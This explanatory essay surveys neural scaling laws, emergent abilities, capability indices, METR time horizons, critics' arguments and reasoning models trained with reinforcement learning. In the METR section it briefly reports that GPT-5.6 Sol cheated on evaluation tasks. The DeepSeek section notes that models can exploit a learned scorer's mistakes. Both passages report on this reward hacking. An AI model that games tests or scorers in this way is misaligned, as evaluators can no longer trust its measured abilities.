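
### Are the exponents universal?

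Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combined this result with two others into a broader claim. They argue that today's language models all share the same exponents and that only the coefficients, the constants in front of the power laws, depend on the data and the design. Their formula is

L = L₀ + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

L₀ is the irreducible loss, ℓ is the number of layers and τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The time term comes from the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. When the correct distribution is sharply peaked, with one token nearly certain, the gradients shrink as a power law during training, and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3) for a wide range of data. The depth term arises because many layers make similar small corrections, whose errors average out.

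The familiar scaling law follows from this formula. A Transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so if width and depth grow together, N is proportional to m³. Both size terms then fall as N^(−1/3). If each step uses new text, D grows roughly in proportion to τ, which gives

L = L₀ + c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3)

This is Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with both exponents fixed at 1/3, close to the refitted Chinchilla values of 0.348 and 0.366. With the best split, the reducible loss should fall as C^(−1/6), an exponent of 0.167, and the refitted formula gives 0.178. Liu and Gore also fitted the Pythia models and a third family, Farseer. When they let the time exponent vary for four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37.

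If Liu and Gore are right, better data or a modified Transformer would shift the curve without making it steeper. The coefficients would determine the best ratio of width to depth, about 64 for the Chinchilla experiments, and the best number of tokens per parameter. Liu and Gore also suggest that developers may lack training steps more than text, so repeating diverse data could substitute for collecting more. But Muennighoff and colleagues found that the gains from repetition end after about 40 passes, which limits this substitution.

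The agreement with Chinchilla is good, but several theories can fit a curve with an adjustable floor and adjustable coefficients. The Pythia models also cover too narrow a range of widths and depths to test those two terms well. Henighan and colleagues' exponents for model size are harder to reconcile with the claim, because those for images and mathematics were all below 1/4. The softmax argument may not apply to images, since pixels are often unpredictable, but that doesn't explain the result for mathematics, where a problem has one right answer. Chen and colleagues also obtained larger exponents for compute by changing the network's design. Liu and Gore allow for other classes of network with other exponents, which would accommodate such results but makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

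In 2026, Cagnetta and colleagues calculated an exponent for data of 0.14 to 0.19 from the statistics of language. Liu and Gore accept that this matches early training but suggest that their own exponent of 1/3 applies later, when the model's predictions become sharply peaked. In *On the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws*, also from 2026, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov trained Transformers to predict random walks on graphs and found scaling laws even where the data contained no power law. If this is right, scaling laws don't require a power law in the data, although one may still set the exponent when it is present.

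### Choosing the examples

These data calculations all assume that examples arrive at random. In the table above, learning 1,000 quanta takes 16 million random examples, because most examples cover quanta the network has already learned. Picking out ten examples of each quantum would reduce the total to 10,000 and raise the exponent for data from 1/2 to 1.

Selection can even replace the power law with an exponential. Suppose a learner has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, by testing whether it is solid at various temperatures. Twenty tests at random temperatures narrow the possible melting points to a range of about 10 degrees on average, and forty narrow it to about 5. If each test is instead at the middle of the remaining range, twenty tests narrow it to about 0.0001 degrees, and each further test halves it again.

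In *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws*, Sorscher and colleagues (2022) showed in theory that discarding the least informative training examples could produce such an exponential fall. They also measured improvement faster than a power law in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and pictures of house numbers. The method needs a good way to rank examples, and most existing rankings they tried worked poorly on ImageNet. The selected examples also have to come from a larger pool that must keep growing, so selection saves more on training than on collecting data. Still, the result shows that the slow power law is partly due to how people choose training data.

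### Which explanations compete?

| Explanation | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data | What would change the exponents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surface of d dimensions | 4/d | 4/d | The dimension of the data |
| Quanta | α | α/(1+α) | How quickly skills and facts become rarer |
| Power-law spectrum | α | α | How variation is spread over directions |
| Universal exponents | 1/3 | 1/3 | A different kind of network or training |

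The surface and the spectrum are largely two descriptions of the same thing. Bahri and colleagues showed that smooth functions on a d-dimensional surface normally have a power-law spectrum, with α proportional to 1/d.

Quanta and surfaces may also be compatible. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) modelled data as randomly filled sites on a grid, where neighbouring filled sites belong to the same subtask. When few sites are filled, they form separate clusters that act like quanta. Above a critical density, one giant cluster dominates and acts like a single surface. But at the critical density in six or more dimensions, the model gives an exponent for data of about 1/2, well above the values for language. It also does not specify how to convert its units of model size into parameters.

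The main disagreement is over whether the data determine the exponent. An experiment could settle much of it by training one model design, with the same settings, on artificial texts that differ only in how often rare facts appear. The model sizes would have to span several orders of magnitude, and the irreducible loss should be known exactly, because an error in it changes the measured slope. If the data determine the exponent, the loss curves should have different slopes, whereas if Liu and Gore are right, the slopes should be the same once the models are large and well trained.

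Distinguishing learning in quanta from smooth learning requires a separate test. Michaud and colleagues proposed training several copies of each model from different random starting points and tracking the loss on individual tokens. If the loss on a token, averaged over the copies, still dropped suddenly at one model size, random variation between runs could not be the cause.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic that such questions have answers. They compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws, which astronomers used before anyone could derive them. Their evidence that a theory is forming includes solvable models such as linear networks, simpler behaviour in the limit of infinite width, and regularities that recur across very different networks. They write that "we still do not know" why the loss follows a power law or what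 determines the exponent. Michaud, who proposed the quanta, is one of the 14 authors.

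## Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

A scaling law predicts a language model's loss, which measures how well it guesses the next token. It does not directly predict how well the model will do what people want it to do, such as answer questions and write programs. Brown and colleagues provided the first broad evidence on how loss and ability are related when they trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and gave them all the same tests.

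### Learning from examples in the prompt

Developers had usually adapted a pretrained model to a task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues left GPT-3's parameters unchanged and put examples in the prompt, the text that the model continues. To test addition, they wrote 50 solved sums followed by an unsolved one, and the model predicted the next tokens. They called this in-context learning, or few-shot learning when the prompt contained several examples, usually 10 to 100.

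These are the few-shot accuracies of four of the eight models, in percent:

| Task | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 7.0 | 32.1 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 33.5 | 54.9 | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| Word analogies from a college entrance exam | 30.5 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 65.2 |
| Two-digit addition | 2.0 | 4.5 | 55.5 | 100 |
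| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 0.1 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (ANLI) | 32.1 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 36.8 |
| Reading a word spelled backwards | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The size of a drop in loss is a poor guide to how much any one ability will improve. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, increasing a model's parameters from 13 billion to 175 billion should lower its loss by about 18%. Between those sizes, GPT-3 went from solving about half of the two-digit addition problems to solving all of them, and its trivia score rose by 14 points. On ANLI, its score barely rose above the 33% expected from guessing.

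Only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test appeared in GPT-3's training text, and its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, so it had not simply memorised the sums. The examples in the prompt also made a large difference. When the largest model had to remove inserted symbols, it scored 8% with an instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with 100. Such puzzles are rare on the web, so the model probably worked out the task from the prompt. It must have learned to translate during pretraining, however, so the examples in translation prompts only showed it which skill to use.

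### Emergent abilities

Accuracy on two-digit addition rose only from 2% to 12% as models grew from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, then rose sharply in larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of similar cases and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In these cases, accuracy stays near chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then climbs, so the climb can't be predicted by extending the flat part of the curve.

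| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight-digit addition, helped by training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Mathematical word problems, helped by examples with written-out reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
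| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

LaMDA and PaLM were Google models. GPT-3 had done no better than chance on the task in the last row, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was its design, which reads text only from left to right. PaLM read text in the same direction and succeeded with about eight times as much compute, so a model with this design could do the task.

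The thresholds also depend on factors other than size. On 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion had not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data as one possible reason.

### Do the jumps come from the scoring?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps result from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

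| Chance of getting one token right, p | Average number of wrong tokens out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right, p^10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of fully correct answers stays below 3% for the first three models and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 questions, the first two models would probably each score zero and seem to lack the ability completely. If the loss on the answer's tokens falls smoothly with size, p rises smoothly too, so accuracy can jump without any sudden change in the model.

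Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth curve. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

They also examined the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-bench. More than 92% appeared under one of two scores: exact match with the right answer, or a multiple-choice score that gives full marks if the model assigns the right option the highest probability and zero otherwise. These are also two of the most common scores in BIG-bench, so the percentage alone is weak evidence that the scores cause the jumps. But LaMDA's jumps disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of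 the model's probabilities. They also made smoothly improving image classifiers appear to jump by counting a success only when a classifier named several images in a row correctly.

The critique explains how a jump can appear, but it doesn't let us predict the model size at which p will reach 90%. That matters to users because a nearly correct answer may be useless. If the right sum is 9,724, the answer 2,724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises this objection to counting wrong tokens.

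Some jumps also remain under smoother scores. Wei and colleagues considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and called it incomplete, because sharp rises also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be entirely right. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted MMLU results against pretraining loss. Performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained when they used the Brier score or the probability of the correct answer.

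Chance in training may explain some of the remaining jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that learned addition from different random starting points. Their results on longer sums fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure. If size mainly changes a model's odds of landing in the better cluster, training only one model at each size can make performance appear to jump at an arbitrary size.

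Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility that some jumps in capability are real. They found it plausible that a task needs several of what Michaud and colleagues call quanta, separate skills and facts that a network either has or lacks. A model would then fail at the task until it had learned all of them, even while its average loss fell smoothly.

### Predicting abilities in advance

Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own computer code, which was not in the training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the method, which was to fit a power law with a floor to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

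OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs in a test called HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The formula was

−average of log(pass rate) = α/C^k

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, C is training compute, and α and k are fitted constants. The logarithm removes the distortion shown in the table of p^10. If a program of L tokens works only when every token is right, its pass rate is p^L, and the logarithm of that is L × log p, which changes smoothly. In an invented example, a model solves 10% of attempts, so the left side is 2.30. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers this by 40%, the next three models will solve 25%, 44% and 61%.

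OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI also used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts. The method can therefore predict how much a weak ability will improve with scale, but not the emergence of an ability that small models lack. OpenAI reported no such forecast for the simulated bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in the bottom 10%.

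Independent researchers have found such predictions much less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how accuracy relates to loss. Accuracy followed a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 (39%). As the loss fell, accuracy on the other 28 was noisy, showed no trend, jumped, changed direction or got worse.

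The text used to measure the loss also mattered. At the same loss on web text, models trained on the RedPajama collection answered questions about conversations better than models trained on the C4 collection. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on computer code instead, the order reversed. Some of the irregularity may come from testing only small models. In one of the two studies they compared, the largest model had a billion parameters, and a test of yes-or-no questions showed no trend because the models' losses were too similar.

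*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies another problem with multiple-choice tests, which is that the score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the right option a probability of 35% answers correctly if the other three get 25%, 20% and 20%, but incorrectly if one of them gets 40%. Forecasting the right option's probability is therefore not enough to predict the score.

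Loss is a much better guide to ability when models are trained on the same text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss then corresponds to ability even across models with different sizes, architectures and tokenizers. Models that differ in their training data or further training can have the same loss but different abilities.

### When larger models do worse

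On some tasks, larger models score lower, which researchers call inverse scaling. The TruthfulQA benchmark contains questions that many people answer wrongly, and larger GPT-3 models were more likely than smaller ones to repeat common falsehoods. A model trained to predict human text lowers its loss by reproducing common mistakes, so better prediction can make it less truthful.

Performance that declines with model size sometimes improves again at a larger size. The largest Gopher model scored more than 20 points above chance on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest for examples of inverse scaling, asks whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. In the prompt's examples, good bets win and bad bets lose, but in the test questions, good bets lose or bad bets win. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, apparently because they learned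 to judge by the outcome, while GPT-4 did well. Extrapolating the decline would have given a wrong prediction, as would extrapolating the flat part of an emergent ability's curve.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual tests stop being useful once the best models score close to 100%. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests so that old and new models can share one scale. It gives each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which sets how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is

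1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of α = 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88%, and one two units below scores 12%. If model A scores 88% on an old test and 12% on a new one, the new test must be four units harder. If model B scores 50% on the new test, it is two units more capable than A, even though B never took the old test. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once.

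Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from 2025, has 150. At the end of 2025 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 points a year before. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

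Because the index combines different abilities into one number, a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at planning can have the same score as one with the opposite strengths. The points also have no meaning outside the scale, so a doubling of the yearly gain does not show that models' usefulness grew twice as fast. An index built from standard tests also misses whatever those tests leave out. Hong gave six models, including the two leaders, real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for employees.

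### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model has an even chance of completing. METR estimates it in three steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR averages the times of the successful attempts, or uses expert estimates where it has no reliable times.
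2. The AI model attempts each task six times, with access to tools.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time and finds where it crosses 50%.

A hypothetical model with a two-hour horizon might complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 20-hour tasks. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model reliably does two hours of work, or that it works for two hours. GPT-5 has a measured horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

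METR's early estimates of the time horizon were 2 seconds for GPT-2, 9 seconds for GPT-3 and about 5 minutes for GPT-4. The horizon at first doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 revision, put recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. Growth had not slowed by November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year, and says GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

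The longest horizons are also the least certain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set took people 16 hours or more, and METR called estimates above 16 hours unreliable. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 also depended on how METR counted cheating. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left out those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

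Multiplying human time by the same factor can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the earlier exponential growth in horizons may reflect this range where difficulty hardly rises.

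METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. The new set included longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When AI models designed new evaluations of AI, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Success on checkable tasks had continued to grow exponentially, but these results give no reason to assume judgement had improved at the same rate.

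### Marcus's wall

In his March 2022 article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, like Moore's law, and that they measured how well models predict words rather than how well they understand them. He wrote that scaling had already begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules.

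Marcus was wrong if he meant by the wall that progress was about to stall. GPT-4 appeared a year later and scored 86.4% on MMLU, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5, and the time horizon has since grown from minutes to days. But he was right to distinguish word prediction from ability, as the 28 irregular tasks in Lourie and colleagues' study show. Models also remained unreliable. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 still invented facts and made reasoning errors, and in late 2026 the best models fell short on Epoch AI's real work.

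Marcus's remedy of using symbolic methods is harder to judge. The models that METR tests can write and run programs, so they can do some of the exact calculation he wanted from those methods. But the neural network's output determines when these tools are used, and its developers did not have to build in rules for reasoning.

### LeCun's argument about text prediction

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist in 2022, argued that text contains too little information about the physical world. For example, when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He thought no text explained this, so even a far larger successor to GPT-3 would never learn it from text. In *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022), he and the philosopher Jacob Browning concluded that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence.

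Brown and colleagues gave this view some support when they found that GPT-3 had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. But later models correctly answer questions like the one about the table, so the specific prediction failed. Text evidently implies many physical facts that nobody states.

LeCun's second argument uses the same formula as the critique of emergence. If each token has probability e of introducing an error the answer can't recover from, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. He concluded that models that write one token at a time could not be made reliable without a major redesign.

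LeCun's arithmetic is right if mistakes are permanent, but a model that can run its program, read the error message and try again recovers from many of them. If it corrects 99 of every 100 mistakes, e falls to 0.01%, and the chance of getting through 1,000 tokens rises to 90%. Tasks that take people a week require far more than 1,000 tokens, so models that complete them must make very few serious mistakes or correct most of them. METR's curves show that every model is less likely to succeed at longer tasks, as LeCun argued.

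LeCun's broader claim about language alone remains untested. GPT-4 already accepted images as well as text, and later systems also learned through reinforcement learning and from the results of their own actions. Systems built around a language model can do much more than LeCun expected, but their success doesn't show that predicting text would have been enough.

### Chollet's ARC tests

François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high score on a familiar task can reflect huge amounts of practice. He defined intelligence instead as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, contains puzzles made of coloured grids. A few pairs of grids show a rule, such as filling every enclosed shape with a colour, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers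 should not help.

Chollet predicted that larger language models would not solve such puzzles by pretraining alone, and for several years he was right. ARC Prize reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and that GPT-4o, with far more training, scored only 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering, and had included public ARC puzzles in its training. Chollet called the result a breakthrough and took it as evidence that progress had needed a new approach.

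Harder versions of the test followed, and AI systems caught up with them quickly:

| Test | Early result | Result in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2, harder grid puzzles | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, interactive games without instructions | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% with the standard set-up, 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

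The early results come from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), by Chollet and colleagues, and from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. Zvi quotes the foundation's November results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

These scores disprove the claim that systems built on language models cannot handle unfamiliar puzzles. Chollet's narrower prediction about pretraining alone has held up better, since the large gains came after developers added reinforcement learning and more inference compute. He also defines intelligence partly by how much experience a system needs to acquire a skill. We cannot judge that from a score of 95.8% without knowing how many similar puzzles the model practised on.

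## Can capability grow without a lower pretraining loss?

The first large gains on Chollet's puzzles came when many people had begun to doubt that bigger pretraining runs were worth their cost. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall". Two months later, Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that there was growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall", and that AI companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer.

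### The slowdown debate

In November 2024 Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that May to found the company Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the gains from enlarging pretraining had levelled off. He said the 2010s had been the age of scaling and researchers were now looking for the next thing. In December he told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power was still growing but "we have but one internet". In a November 2025 interview, he dated the age of scaling to 2020–2025 and doubted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI. He had a stake in this view, since his company was betting on research and had far less money than OpenAI.

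OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It cost developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems and GPT-4.5 solved 37%. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, solved 87%. Altman warned users that GPT-4.5 would not do especially well on benchmarks, and Marcus called it a "nothing burger". OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service within five months.

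Most reports of a slowdown did not say whether the new models' loss was higher than the scaling laws predicted, or whether it fell as predicted and users noticed little difference. Only a higher loss than predicted would count against the laws, which have always implied diminishing returns. Under the 2020 law, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%. In the loss record that OpenAI published in November 2026, GPT-4.5's loss is clearly lower than GPT-4o's, so the larger model did predict text better. The record doesn't include compute, so it can't show whether the improvement was as large as a scaling law would predict.

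Raschka thinks the record confirms that pretraining never plateaued and had merely become boring while most attention went to reinforcement learning. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from GPT-4.5, came from what the company did after pretraining.

### Trading training for search

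Research on game-playing programs had already shown that compute used during play can replace compute used in training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this tradeoff in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, an AlphaZero player explores a tree of possible continuations, using its network to choose which ones to explore. The trees had 64 positions during training. Jones then tested the trained players with trees of 1 to 512 positions and compared their results.

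On a 9-by-9 board, a player with ten times as much training compute needed only about a fifteenth as much compute during play to reach the same strength. This trade-off ended when the search tree held only one position, because no search was left to remove. Jones had expected improvements to take much less compute during play than in training, and was surprised that one kind of compute could replace the other so easily. The likely explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve moves in every position the player might meet.

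A developer pays for training once but for search at every move, so the more moves a system will make, the more the developer should spend on training rather than search. For the same reason, developers train small language models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

Search had limits even in Hex, where each player's strength levelled off as its search tree grew. Hex also has exact rules, so a program can work out the position that follows each move and who has won. Language models have no such rules for most of the questions people ask them.

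### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

A simple way to use inference compute is to have a language model attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of failure on any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. But in 2024 Bradley Brown and others found a power law when they averaged over collections of problems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attributed the difference to the mix of easy and hard problems.

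| Attempts, k | Chance of failure when p = 10% | Chance of failure when p = 1% | Average failure when p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 0.004% | 0.1% |

The last column is the average of (1 − p)^k over all values of p, which equals 1/(k + 1). Ten times as many attempts therefore leave about a tenth as many problems unsolved, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

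Suppose a model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt. After k attempts, it has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k and failed those with p well below 1/k, so the failure rate is roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If that share is proportional to (1/k)^b, the failure rate falls as a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average across problems requires such a tail of very hard problems. Data from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems fitted this account. In Michaud and colleagues' quanta model, a power law likewise comes from a long tail of rarely used skills and facts.

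A thousand attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. Tests can identify a working computer program, and a proof checker can identify a valid formal proof. For other questions, a developer can take the model's most common answer, but this works only if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's o1, which it previewed in September 2024, used inference compute to write one long chain of reasoning before answering. It could check its steps and abandon an approach that was failing. OpenAI reported that its accuracy on the AIME rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, both for compute spent on reinforcement learning and for compute spent on answering. The 2024 exam also showed how long reasoning and repeated attempts can work together:

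| Method | Share of AIME problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 12% |
| o1, one attempt | 74% |
| o1, most common of 64 answers | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 answers as ranked by a learned scoring function | 93% |

When accuracy rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, and the line has to flatten before 100%. Sampling 64 answers from o1 instead of one raised its score by 9 points and took 64 times as much compute.

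### The reinforcement-learning loop

OpenAI did not publish its training method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, described one in detail. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without showing it any worked solutions by people. Training repeated these steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question, each with its reasoning first.
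2. A program scores the answers by fixed rules. It compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs computer code on a set of tests. Answers in the required format earn an additional reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update to the parameters makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. Limits on the size of the change keep training stable.
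5. The updated model moves on to new questions.

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, it scores +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the question contributes nothing to training. The method therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time.

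Training ran for 10,400 updates of 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers, accuracy reached 86.7%. The model's answers grew much longer, although DeepSeek had not asked for long reasoning. The model increasingly went back over its steps and tried alternatives, because answers reached this way were more often right.

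R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek fixed this in R1, the version for users, by adding examples of readable reasoning and further training. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to score answers to reasoning problems, because a model under heavy training can learn to exploit the scoring network's mistakes instead of answering better.

### Curves with a ceiling

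R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They also report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1. To learn what such increases achieve, they spent over 400,000 GPU-hours training models on mathematics problems and measured the share of new problems that the models solved. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

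R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after training compute C, R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In an invented example, a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the midpoint after 1,000 GPU-hours. If B is 2, it solves 40% of the problems after 1,000 hours, 56% after 3,000 and 59.6% after 10,000. Further training can add at most 0.4 points.

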